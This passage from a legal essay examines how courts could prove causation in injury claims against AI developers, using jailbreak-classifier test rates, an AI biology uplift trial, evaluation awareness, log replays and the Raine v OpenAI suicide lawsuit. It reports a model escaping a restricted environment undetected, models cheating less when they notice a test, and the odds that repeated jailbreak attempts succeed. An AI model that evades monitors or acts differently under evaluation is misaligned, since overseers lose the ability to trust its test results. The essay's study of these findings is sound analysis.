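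Simons points out that courts have made exceptions to the usual rules on causation without inventing a new kind of injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a man and one of them hit him, but nobody could tell which. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. It did not say that each had deprived the man of a chance to escape. Simons sees loss of chance as a similar exception to the ordinary rule of proof, which courts can limit to recurring situations with reliable statistics.

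His criticism of the injury view is convincing, at least for physical harm. The semi-finalist in *Chaplin* had a contract that entitled her to compete, whereas the patient in *Herskovits* went to the doctor to stay alive, and his chance of survival mattered only because he might have lived. The disadvantage of the partial-proof view is that it openly departs from the usual standard, so courts need a reason not to depart from it everywhere.

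### Why not every tort?

Pressman doubts that there is such a reason. He accepts the ratio method and argues that courts should award partial damages in all tort cases, through two reforms he calls Expansion and Symmetry. Expansion would let claimants outside medicine recover part of their loss when they cannot prove causation by the usual standard. Symmetry would reduce the damages of claimants who meet that standard but whose probability of causation is below 100 percent.

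His examples show how differently American courts treat similar evidence. The last column applies the ratio method to the risks he reports.

| Case | Risk without and with the defendant's conduct | What the claimant received | Share under Pressman's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Herskovits*, late cancer diagnosis | 61% and 75% | Part of the damages | 19% |
| *McBride v. United States*, negligent heart treatment | 15% and 30–35% | Full damages | 50–57% |
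| *Marder v. G.D. Searle*, contraceptive device | 3% and 3.9–5.7% | Nothing | 23–47% |
| *Manko v. United States*, swine flu vaccine | 3.4 times as high with the vaccine | Full damages | 71% |

Pressman argues for Expansion on the grounds that the reasons for partial damages are not specific to medicine. If it is unfair to give nothing to a patient who may have died because of a doctor's mistake, it is also unfair to give nothing to someone who may have become ill because of a company's product.

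The argument for Symmetry is that a company pays for more harm than it caused if courts award proportional damages when the probability of causation is below 50 percent and full damages when it is above. Suppose a company faces ten victims in case A and another ten in case B, each with a loss of £100,000. The missing filters caused £400,000 of harm in case A and £700,000 in case B, for a total of £1.1 million. Proportional damages in case A and full damages in case B would cost the company £1.4 million. Proportional damages in both cases would cost it £1.1 million.

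The ordinary rule would charge the company £1 million, which is also close to the right total, because it underpays the victims in case A and overpays those in case B. Pressman concedes that the rule's errors can cancel out in this way. But they don't cancel out if all of a company's cases fall below 50 percent, and he thinks fairness requires the right award in each case, given the evidence, not just on average.

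The proposal would be costly if courts had to estimate the probability of causation in every accident. Simons gives the example of a teenager who runs around a corner in a supermarket and slips on a floor with slightly too much wax. No study is likely to show how much the wax increased the risk. Pressman agrees that reliable figures matter, but would let courts decide case by case whether they exist. He also notes that there are some good data outside medicine, such as cancer rates among people exposed to pesticides.

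Pressman is less convincing when he suggests that Symmetry might add little work because a court already has to estimate the probability to know whether it exceeds 50 percent. At present, a judge who puts the probability between 60 and 95 percent can stop there. Under Symmetry, each percentage point in a £1 million claim would be worth £10,000, so both sides would have a reason to keep arguing. Pressman would presume some probabilities to be zero or one unless a party produced contrary evidence, which would help in simple accidents but not in disputes over a chatbot's safeguards.

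Symmetry would also reduce the damages of people who would win today. In case B, each of the ten victims would receive £70,000 instead of £100,000, including the seven whom the filter would have saved. Pressman can reply that under today's rule, three of the ten would be paid for injuries the company did not cause. He found only one court that explicitly adopted symmetry, New Jersey's Supreme Court in *Scafidi v. Seiler* (1990), and that court limited it to patients who were already ill.

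The argument for Expansion is stronger because Expansion takes nothing away from victims. A court could accept it for claims with good data and keep full damages above 50 percent, but defendants would then pay somewhat too much overall. Pressman thinks this would be unfair, and he acknowledges that some readers may see his demand for consistency as a reason to reject partial damages altogether.

### Which reasons apply to AI developers?

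Some lawyers would limit the doctrine to doctors because doctors undertake to give their patients the best chance of recovery. That argument could extend the doctrine to a company that offers a medical chatbot as a way to get sound advice, or a crisis chatbot to people at risk of suicide, because the users, like patients, rely on the company to improve their prospects. The argument fits the neighbour less well, since the company promised him nothing and he may never have heard of it.

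Simons doubts that the undertaking should matter so much. A landlord may have a legal duty to protect tenants from violent attacks without having volunteered to. If the landlord carelessly omits a precaution that might have prevented an attack, the tenant faces much the same uncertainty about causation as a patient does. Simons would still refuse the tenant partial damages, but for different reasons. There are no reliable figures, and there is less danger of a pocket of immunity.

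Pressman summarises another argument based on the doctor's duty, from Geistfeld's *Duty-Preserving Tort Rules* (2024). Doctors must treat even very sick patients competently. If a careless doctor could always avoid liability by pointing out that the patient would probably have died anyway, the duty would mean nothing for those patients. Geistfeld would therefore ignore the existing illness when deciding liability and consider it only when calculating damages. Pressman objects that whether a duty becomes meaningless depends on how narrowly one defines the group of patients.

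The same argument fits a crisis chatbot well. Many of its users are already in danger when they start a conversation, and the company built it for them. If their earlier state of mind always defeated their families' claims, the company's duty to respond carefully would have no legal effect for the people who needed it most.

The lost chance is smaller when a developer skips an evaluation than when a doctor gives careless advice. Suppose a medical chatbot tells a man with chest pain to rest, and he dies. Prompt treatment would have given him a 40 percent chance of survival. A doctor who carelessly gave the same advice would have deprived him of that whole chance. But if the company's breach was skipping an evaluation that had only a 45 percent chance of leading to correct advice, the lost chance is 0.45 × 0.40, or 18 percent, assuming he would have followed the advice. His family would recover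 £18,000 of every £100,000 in losses.

The neighbour's best argument is that the ordinary rule creates a pocket of immunity. Suppose reasonable care requires only the basic filter, and the company's own tests show that the filter would prevent 40 percent of these injuries. The company then knows before release that no victim is likely to win under the ordinary rule on the figures alone. In this respect, the company is more like the doctor with very sick patients than the boat owner, even though it has no relationship with the neighbour.

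This argument does not extend to every missing safeguard. If the company does not know whether a filter would stop 20 percent of such attacks or 80 percent, it cannot count on avoiding liability, and a court would have no figure for calculating partial damages. The case for paying the neighbour £40,000 is strongest when the tests are good but no log shows whether the attacker would have given up.

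## Estimating the risk with and without a safeguard

The neighbour's £40,000 assumes that the filter would have prevented 40 percent of such injuries. In a real case, somebody has to measure p1, the risk without the filter, and p0, the risk with it. They could test the same model with and without the filter, run a trial in which only some people get help from AI, or compare incident rates before and after a company introduced a safeguard.

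### The same model, with and without a filter

The simplest experiment is to send the same harmful requests to a model twice, once with the filter off and once with it on. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran this experiment with classifiers, which are programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

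If a court takes those rates as p1 and p0, the attributable fraction is:

(0.86 − 0.044) / 0.86 = 0.949, or about 95 percent

That is far above the civil threshold of 50 percent, though short of the 99 percent in case C.

The success rates depend heavily on which prompts the testers use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the research paper behind the announcement of the same name, also reports results for a random sample of prompts from people Anthropic had invited to attack the system. About 14 percent of these prompts succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training, and 0.5 percent succeeded when classifiers checked both inputs and outputs. The first rate is about a sixth of the 86 percent in the automated test, but the attributable fraction is 96 percent, almost the same as before. The two tests used slightly different versions of the classifiers, so the agreement may be partly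 luck, but it suggests that the attributable fraction can vary less than the success rates.

The paper also gives figures for more modest safeguards. A classifier that checked only inputs cut the success rate from 14 to 2 percent, an attributable fraction of 86 percent, so a claimant would win whether the court imagined one classifier or two. Ordinary safety training cut the rate from about 16 percent to 14, so a developer who had skipped just this training could argue that it would have stopped only one in eight successful attacks.

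The test results for the 2026 version of the system are harder to use in court, although the system is stronger. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand attempts. This rate can't be compared with the earlier 4.4 percent, because the technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), counts the serious weaknesses that testers discovered, while the earlier figure was the share of prompts that worked. To calculate an attributable fraction, a court would need the rate for an unprotected model on the same measure.

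Other results measure the effort needed to defeat a safeguard. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, timed its testers as they looked for a general way round a model's safety rules. The time needed rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A determined attacker may have several hours to spare, so a court cannot turn that figure into a probability without knowing how long the attacker in the case would have tried.

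Tests of monitoring also require a choice between counting all runs and counting only those in which the model attempts something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) studied how well monitors catch AI agents that do such things. In one simulation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped from a restricted computer environment without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, as the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). But the model refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, so it escaped undetected in only about 16 percent of them. The lower figure is the better estimate of risk because the model's tendency to refuse is part of its behavior. For earlier models, the rate per attempt was below 15 percent, so a developer can't rely on a test of its old model to show how well monitoring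 would have worked on the new one.

Filter tests can also supply a figure missing earlier. When the company has the burden of proof in case A, the outcome depends on whether the filter itself would have caused at least one injury per million uses by refusing an innocent question. The 2026 classifiers refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries during a month of real use, or about 500 in a million. One in 500 of those refusals would have to injure somebody to reach the threshold. That seems unlikely for most questions, so a company with such figures would have a good chance of meeting its burden.

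### Twenty attempts instead of one

A filter that stops 95.6 percent of attempts does not stop 95.6 percent of attackers, because they can try again. Suppose an attacker is willing to make 20 attempts, and each has an independent 4.4 percent chance of getting past the classifiers. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.044)^20 = 0.593, or about 59 percent

Without the classifiers, the attacker is almost certain to succeed. The attributable fraction is therefore (1 − 0.593) / 1, or about 41 percent, so the neighbour loses, even though the same test results gave 95 percent for a single attempt.

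| Attempts | Success without classifiers (p1) | Success with classifiers (p0) | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 4.4% | 95% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 36% | 64% |
| 15 | Almost 100% | 49% | 51% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 59% | 41% |

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is unrealistic. One person's attempts tend to resemble each other, and some people are much better than others at getting past the classifiers. At the extreme, 4.4 percent of attackers might get through every time and the rest never. The average success rate per attempt and the share of attackers who succeed after 20 attempts would then both be 4.4 percent, and the attributable fraction would stay at about 95 percent. Whenever attackers differ in skill and don't improve, assuming independence makes the filter look less useful than it is, which favours the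 company.

Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 suggests that this error can be large. According to Anthropic, 13,960 people had more than 800,000 chats with a protected model, an average of about 57 each, trying to get it to answer eight forbidden questions. If each chat had had an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, someone who had 57 chats would have had a 92 percent chance of getting an answer to at least one question. Only 339 people, or 2.4 percent, did. Part of the gap must have other causes, since many visitors probably gave up after a few chats and their prompts were probably weaker than those in the automated test.

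Learning has the opposite effect. If people learn from each refusal what to change, later attempts are more likely to succeed, and a calculation based on the average may overstate the filter's effectiveness. In the demonstration, nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. An ordinary attacker would learn more slowly, because Anthropic's participants had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough. The company also left the classifiers unchanged, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them.

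For most attackers the first error is probably the larger one, so 41 percent is better read as a low estimate for someone who would try 20 times. The court still has to decide how many times this user would have tried, and the chat log can be misleading because an unfiltered chatbot may well give the recipe at the first request. A log with a single request is weak evidence that the user would have given up after a refusal, since he never received one. The rate at which users of a filtered chatbot try again after a refusal would be more useful evidence, and a developer can measure it.

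### From an answer to an injury

These experiments measure harmful answers, and nobody carried out the instructions in them. In the paper's comparison of safeguards, a prompt counted as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as one from a model with no safety training.

Suppose one in a hundred people who get an answer go on to injure someone, whether or not there is a filter. That rate cancels out, as harmless uses did earlier, so the attributable fraction is still 95 percent.

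The injury rate does not cancel if the people who get past a filter differ from the rest. They may be more determined. If five in a hundred of them injure someone, the filter reduces injuries from 0.86 to 0.22 per hundred attackers, and the attributable fraction falls to 74 percent. But the answers they get may be worse. Anthropic found that some attack methods reduced a model's score on a test of advanced science from 74 percent to as little as 32 percent.

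The experiments also leave out users who find the instructions elsewhere after a refusal. That omission could be much more serious, and measuring its effect requires studying people.

### People with and without AI help

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance, so that the groups are alike apart from the help they get. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work that could also be misused.

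The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 using harmless materials to work on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

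In the main result, four of the 77 people with AI help completed all three central tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The risk ratio was 0.79, and the data are roughly compatible with true ratios from 0.24 to 2.62 (the 95 percent confidence interval). If AI help had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a result at least this favourable to it about 76 percent of the time.

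So the trial did not show whether AI help made completion more likely or made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people finished that the trial lost most of its statistical power. If AI help had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time.

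A claimant who relied on the main result would lose because it does not support causation. But a company that had to disprove causation could not rely on it either, because the interval reaches 2.62, which means AI help could have more than doubled the chance of success.

The result for one of the individual tasks, growing cells, is more informative. The success rate was 68.8 percent with AI and 55.3 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual level for statistical significance. The risk ratio is 1.25, and a standard approximation puts its interval between about 0.97 and 1.6. This result is worse for a claimant than the main one, although it looks better, because even the upper end of the interval gives an attributable fraction of only about 38 percent. For this task, the trial is fairly good evidence that most of the people who succeeded with AI would have succeeded without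 it.

The trial compared access to AI with no access. It did not test a safeguard, but it shows the most that one could achieve, because a perfect filter, which blocked every dangerous answer, would leave users where the internet group was, free to search for the same information elsewhere. To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which gave a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task. If that were the true figure for some harm, a perfect filter would prevent 1 − 1/1.42, or 30 percent, of the successes. A filter that removed 95 percent of the extra risk would prevent 28 percent.

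This is the same filter that seemed to prevent 95 percent of successful attacks in the first experiment. The two figures come from different models and different tasks, so no court should combine them this way in a real case. But they show how a company could omit an excellent filter and still escape liability under the ordinary civil rule, because most of the people the filter would have stopped could have managed without the chatbot. The result could be quite different for newer models, or for a recipe that is easy to follow but hard to find. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the greatest harm the best models could do.

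### An interval on both sides of 50 percent

Uncertainty in a risk ratio carries over to the attributable fraction. The pooled estimate of 1.42 has an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Applying the formula 1 − 1/ratio, and treating negative values as zero, gives an attributable fraction of 30 percent with an interval from 0 to 62 percent. The data are therefore compatible with the chatbot having made no difference, but also with any given success probably having depended on it.

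The claimant should still lose on that evidence. A rough calculation from the published interval gives only about a 13 percent chance that the true ratio is above 2. An interval can include 50 percent without values above and below 50 percent being equally likely.

For the same reason, a claimant should sometimes win even though the interval extends below 50 percent. Suppose a company tests the better filter from case B by turning it off for half the uses in the test and on for the other half. The table shows what the company could conclude from tests of different sizes, based on a standard approximation.

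| Uses in each group | Injuries without and with the filter | Attributable fraction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 and 3 | 70% | 0 to 92% |
| 3 million | 30 and 9 | 70% | 37 to 86% |
| 10 million | 100 and 30 | 70% | 55 to 80% |

After three million uses in each group, the interval for the share of injuries the filter would have prevented runs from 37 to 86 percent. The filter might therefore have prevented fewer than half of the injuries, as the company's lawyers would say. But a civil court decides which answer is more likely, and most of the plausible values are above 50 percent. If a judge required the whole interval to be above 50 percent, the neighbour would have to meet the scientific standard of proof as well as the civil one.

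With only 13 injuries, the best estimate is still 70 percent, but it is less certain. One or two more injuries in the filtered group would change it substantially, so a judge could reasonably want other evidence before relying on it.

A narrow interval can also be misleading. Anthropic's 10,000 prompts fix the 95 percent figure to within about half a percentage point, but only for those prompts. The interval excludes the effects of repeated attempts, substitution and the difference between artificial and real attackers, each of which could change the figure far more than chance.

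### Before and after

Counting incidents in real use avoids artificial prompts and laboratory volunteers. If a company recorded ten injuries per million uses before it introduced a filter and six afterwards, it would have the figures for case A. But other things may have changed at the same time.

OpenAI's account of safeguards for models that work on long tasks describes how the company paused its internal use of a new model after several incidents. It turned the failures into new tests, worked on the model's own tendencies, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions rather than each action separately. It found that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is evidence that the changes helped as a package, but a claimant who complained only about missing monitoring could not use it to show what monitoring alone would have prevented.

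The timing of a safeguard can also mislead, because companies tend to act after a bad period, and bad periods often end by themselves. Suppose a chatbot is involved in ten incidents in an average month. After a month with 16, the company adds a filter that does nothing, and the next month is average again. The filter seems to have prevented 38 percent of incidents. Monitoring can make misuse appear to rise, because a company that starts looking for it will find more. If attackers move to a competitor's chatbot, the company's figures improve even though just as many people get hurt.

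Users may also start asking for different things. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives an idea of how much this matters. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. To forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in real use, the researchers had it write the next reply in conversations with an earlier model, and counted the replies that were harmful or deceptive. They made these forecasts before looking at how often it misbehaved after release, then compared the two.

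Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst was 1.7 per 100,000 replies for a form of cheating whose real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which came from using older conversations.

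If a change in what users ask can alter the rate of a problem by a factor of 2.5 with the same model, it could make a useless filter look as if it had prevented 60 percent of incidents. That 2.5-fold change was the largest such effect among 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but a court should still be reluctant to rely on a before-and-after difference of that size without knowing whether users' requests had changed.

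The forecasts would often be too imprecise for a court. Cases A and B differ only by a factor of two in p0, so an error of that size is enough to turn a winning claim into a losing one. The result in Case C could hold despite a much larger error, because even if the filter left five times as many injuries as predicted, it would still have prevented 95 percent of all injuries. An error that multiplies p1 and p0 by the same factor would not matter, because their ratio would stay the same. A company could take advantage of this by running the same real conversations through the same simulation with the filter on and off. The comparison would not show what users do after a refusal, because the method generates only one reply.

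The best design would be a trial in real use, in which the company switched the filter on for a random half of its accounts and compared injury rates in the two halves over the same period, so that changes in the model and its users affected both. The trial would need very many uses to observe enough injuries, and the company could hardly leave half of its users without a filter once it knew that reasonable care required one.

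### Models that recognise a test

Test results are useful in court only if the model behaves in tests much as it does in real use. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this without changing its behavior, so the figure alone does not show that the test results were wrong.

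There is some evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. When peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a test of behaviour, the model's cheating rate fell from 34 percent to 7. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 percent to 53. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a more direct test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed parts of the model's internal activity that represented fake or suspicious content, the model was less likely to mention being tested and misbehaved more.

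In other cases, models behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this in all six models they studied, comparing their responses to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or a false one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. So a court cannot assume that a model's real conduct was worse than its test results.

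When an AI agent behaves differently in tests than in real use, the effect on the attributable fraction depends on which behaviour changes. Suppose an agent causes ten harmful incidents per thousand tasks in real use and monitoring would reduce them to four, so the attributable fraction is 60 percent. If the agent behaves better in tests and both rates halve, the fraction is still 60 percent. But if the agent mainly avoids the obvious misbehaviour that monitoring would catch, a test might show five incidents without monitoring and still four with it. The fraction would then be 20 percent, and the claimant would lose a case they should win. An agent that commits more obvious misbehaviour in tests than in real use would produce the opposite mistake.

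Test awareness matters even more when the breach was a failure to test. In the earlier example, the evaluation had an 80 percent chance of revealing that the chatbot would explain how to make the gas, and a safeguard would then have had an 80 percent chance of stopping the user. If releasing the chatbot after such a finding would have been negligent, the chance of preventing the injury was 64 percent. But if the model often recognised tests and refused when it did, the evaluation might have had only a 50 percent chance of revealing the problem. The chance of preventing the injury would then be 40 percent, so the neighbour would lose and the company would benefit from its model's ability to recognise tests.

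The neighbour's best answer is that a careful developer who knew this would have used a more realistic test. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test in simulated conversations about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. If reasonable care required such a test, the court should ask what it would have revealed, rather than assume a test that the model would have recognised.

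Such tests work best with records of real conversations, which normally only the developer has. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see them because they are private. The neighbour's experts could instead run a model on published collections of chats, an approach Williams and colleagues found less accurate but still informative. The neighbour would still need the company's own records to find out how often its users asked for such recipes, or how many gave up after a refusal.

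## Replaying the incident with the missing safeguard in place

Figures on how often users give up would still describe users in general. If the company also has the attacker's chat log, the neighbour's experts can replay his conversation with the missing safeguard added and see whether the chatbot still gives the recipe. This partly answers Justice Brachtenbach's demand for facts about the individual, because the replay uses this attacker's words. No court has yet received such a replay as evidence, so lawyers have to work out from general rules how a judge would treat it.

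### From a log to a rate

A missing filter is the easiest safeguard to test by replaying the incident. The experts can run the logged request and answer through the filter and see whether it blocks either, without needing the chatbot.

It takes more work to replay a safeguard that changes how the model itself answers. Suppose the company's breach was leaving out a standing instruction, placed before every conversation, to refuse questions about toxic gases. The experts would proceed as follows:

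1. They collect the whole log, including text the attacker never saw, such as the company's other instructions to the model and anything it had stored about him from earlier chats.
2. They restore the version of the model he used, with the same settings and the safeguards it had at the time.
3. They load the conversation up to the message that produced the recipe.
4. They have the model answer that message many times without the missing instruction.
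5. They add the instruction, change nothing else and repeat the runs.
6. Graders who do not know which setup produced an answer count the harmful ones, using a definition that the experts wrote beforehand.

The fourth step may look unnecessary, since the log already records what the chatbot answered. But a model chooses its words partly at random, so the same message can produce a recipe on one run and a refusal on the next. The log records only one of the answers the model might have given. Suppose 200 runs of each setup give these results:

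| Setup | Runs that gave the recipe | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 160 of 200 | 80% | 74 to 85% |
| With the instruction | 24 of 200 | 12% | 8 to 17% |

The attributable fraction is (0.80 − 0.12) / 0.80, or 85 percent, with an interval of 78 to 90 percent by a standard approximation. As with group figures, the fraction is a minimum. The instruction would therefore very probably have prevented this answer, but not with the near certainty that a German prosecutor needs.

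Two hundred runs are enough here because the harmful answer is common. If the model gave the recipe in only four runs without the instruction and two with it, the attributable fraction would be 50 percent, but its interval would extend from 0 to 91 percent. The experts would then need thousands of runs, which a computer can easily do.

A low rate in the original setup could also mean that the experts failed to restore the conditions properly. They can check this by having the restored model answer other, undisputed messages from the log. If its answers differ markedly from the recorded ones, something is missing, perhaps an instruction or a stored memory.

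### When the replay leaves the log behind

The version of the model involved in the incident may no longer be available for the replay. Companies often update a model without changing its name and later withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A withdrawn model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, still exist unless the company deletes them.

Replaying the incident on the successor instead of the original model could mislead the court. The Decoder reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 percent fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o in mental health conversations. If a newer model refuses the attacker's request without the safety instruction, the instruction will seem to make no difference, although the older model may have needed it. The restored original may also detect that the replay is a test and behave differently than it did in the incident.

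A harder problem arises after the first changed answer. In the log, the attacker thanks the chatbot for the recipe. If the chatbot refuses in the replay, his thanks no longer make sense. The experts can stop there or have another model play the attacker and continue the conversation.

Stopping the replay after the chatbot's first reply reliably shows only whether this message would have produced the recipe. Continuing it addresses the question the court cares about, but the result depends on how the simulated attacker behaves. Suppose he rewords his request whenever the chatbot refuses. With the instruction, he eventually succeeds in half of the runs that began with a refusal, so he gets the recipe in 12 + 44 = 56 percent of all runs. Without it, he eventually succeeds in nine in ten of the runs that began with a refusal, so he gets the recipe in 80 + 18 = 98 percent of all runs. The attributable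 fraction falls from 85 percent to (98 − 56) / 98, or 43 percent, so the neighbour would lose.

Each side would build a simulated attacker that suits its case. The experts could reduce this risk by basing the simulation on the attacker's earlier messages and checking it against the behavior of real users. If the company has logs of people who received a refusal, the experts can compare what those people did next with what the simulated users do. A simulation that fails this test should carry little weight. Even if it passes, it describes people who resemble the attacker rather than the attacker himself, so part of the reference-class problem returns.

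Even a reliable replay does not account for substitution. If the attacker would have given up on this chatbot after one refusal, but had a 40 percent chance of causing the same injury with a recipe from elsewhere, the 85 percent falls to 0.85 × 0.60, or 51 percent. The neighbour barely wins, and the result depends on the 40 percent estimate, which did not come from the replay.

### Raine v OpenAI

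These difficulties could arise in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued the company in San Francisco that August. Their *Complaint* (2025) includes claims for negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability.

According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the parents allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, some with more than 90 percent confidence. They say ChatGPT still never ended the conversation, alerted them or directed him to human help. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that they want OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents control over minors' accounts and automatically end conversations about methods of self-harm. They also allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's release to compete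 with Google, making proper safety testing impossible.

A replay would help with some of these safeguards more than others:

| Safeguard | What a replay could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Ending conversations about methods of self-harm | Which message would have ended the conversation, and when | What Adam would have done next |
| Alerting his parents | Which message would have triggered the alert | Whether the alert would have reached them in time, and whether they could have protected him |
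| Verifying age | Very little, because the check comes before the conversation | Whether he would have passed the check or used another chatbot |
| More testing before release | How a corrected model would have answered him | Whether testing would have found the fault, and whether OpenAI would have corrected it |

The experts may be able to test the first two safeguards without running the model. If OpenAI kept the flags and their times, the experts can apply a rule such as "end the conversation at 90 percent confidence" to the log and find the first message that meets it. That message might come months before his death or only hours before, and the earlier it comes, the more time other people would have had to help him.

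Any replay that runs the model should include the full conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, yet give an answer that violates the safeguards after many messages. This is a general tendency that may not have affected Adam's conversations, but experts could test whether it did. They could give the restored model a disputed message by itself, and then again after everything that preceded it. If the model answered safely 95 times in 100 in the first test and only 40 times in 100 in the second, the length of the conversation would explain much of the failure, and an expert who had run only the first test would have greatly underestimated the risk Adam faced.

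OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that he had told ChatGPT about having recurring suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it. The two sides appear to dispute whether ChatGPT directed him to help, and the log should show whether it did.

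If it did so 100 times, the company has a good argument that one more such message would have changed nothing. The argument is weaker against the safeguards the family emphasises. Someone can ignore advice and keep chatting, but cannot continue a conversation the company has ended, and an alert would have brought in his parents, who could have acted even if he did not want help. His earlier suicidal thoughts suggest that he was in danger anyway, but they do not show that he would have died that day, or at all, with better safeguards.

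In California, a jury decides whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Under the standard jury instruction, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the but-for test still applies.

The parties could also dispute which safeguard to use in the replay. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes updates that help the chatbot notice risk as it builds up over time. Those updates did not exist when Adam died, so to replay his conversations with them, the family would have to show that a careful developer would have built something similar by then. California also bars evidence of later precautions as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to improve their products. The state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v International Harvester*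 (1974) that this ban does not apply to strict liability. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* includes both kinds of claim, so a judge might admit such a replay for strict liability and tell the jury to ignore it for negligence.

A judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate 12 wrongful death lawsuits against OpenAI and put them on hold until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among the cases. The group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No court has decided whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

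### Who has the evidence?

A user, or a family with access to the account, can usually obtain the visible conversation. The developer has almost everything else a replay requires, including the hidden instructions, the moderation flags, the settings and the weights. The neighbour is worse off than the Raines because even the visible conversation is in somebody else's account.

American law requires a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Claimants' lawyers often send a letter listing what they want the company to keep. In an AI case, that letter should name the exact model version and its weights as well as the chats, because deleting the model would make a replay impossible even if the company kept every chat.

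Once a federal lawsuit begins, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side inspect, copy, test or sample the other's electronic information, and California has a similar rule. A replay requires the right to test. A judge must weigh the request against its cost and can protect trade secrets. The most practical arrangement may therefore be to keep the model's weights at the company and run the replay on the company's own computers, under a procedure that both sides' experts have approved.

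In *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A claimant who wants one attacker's conversation is asking for much less, though the attacker's privacy still matters.

A federal court can act under Rule 37(e) when a company loses electronic evidence it should have kept, if the company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the evidence and it can't be replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair the damage, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. Only if the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence can the judge tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable, or decide the case against the company. California's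 Evidence Code similarly lets a jury draw conclusions from the wilful suppression of evidence.

These rules do little to help the neighbour if the company routinely deleted the model before anyone thought of suing. The company has not broken Rule 37(e), but the neighbour still cannot run the replay. A court could then reverse the burden of proof, as in *Haft*, at least if a careful developer would have kept the model. Otherwise, a developer's easiest defence against a replay would be to delete its models quickly.

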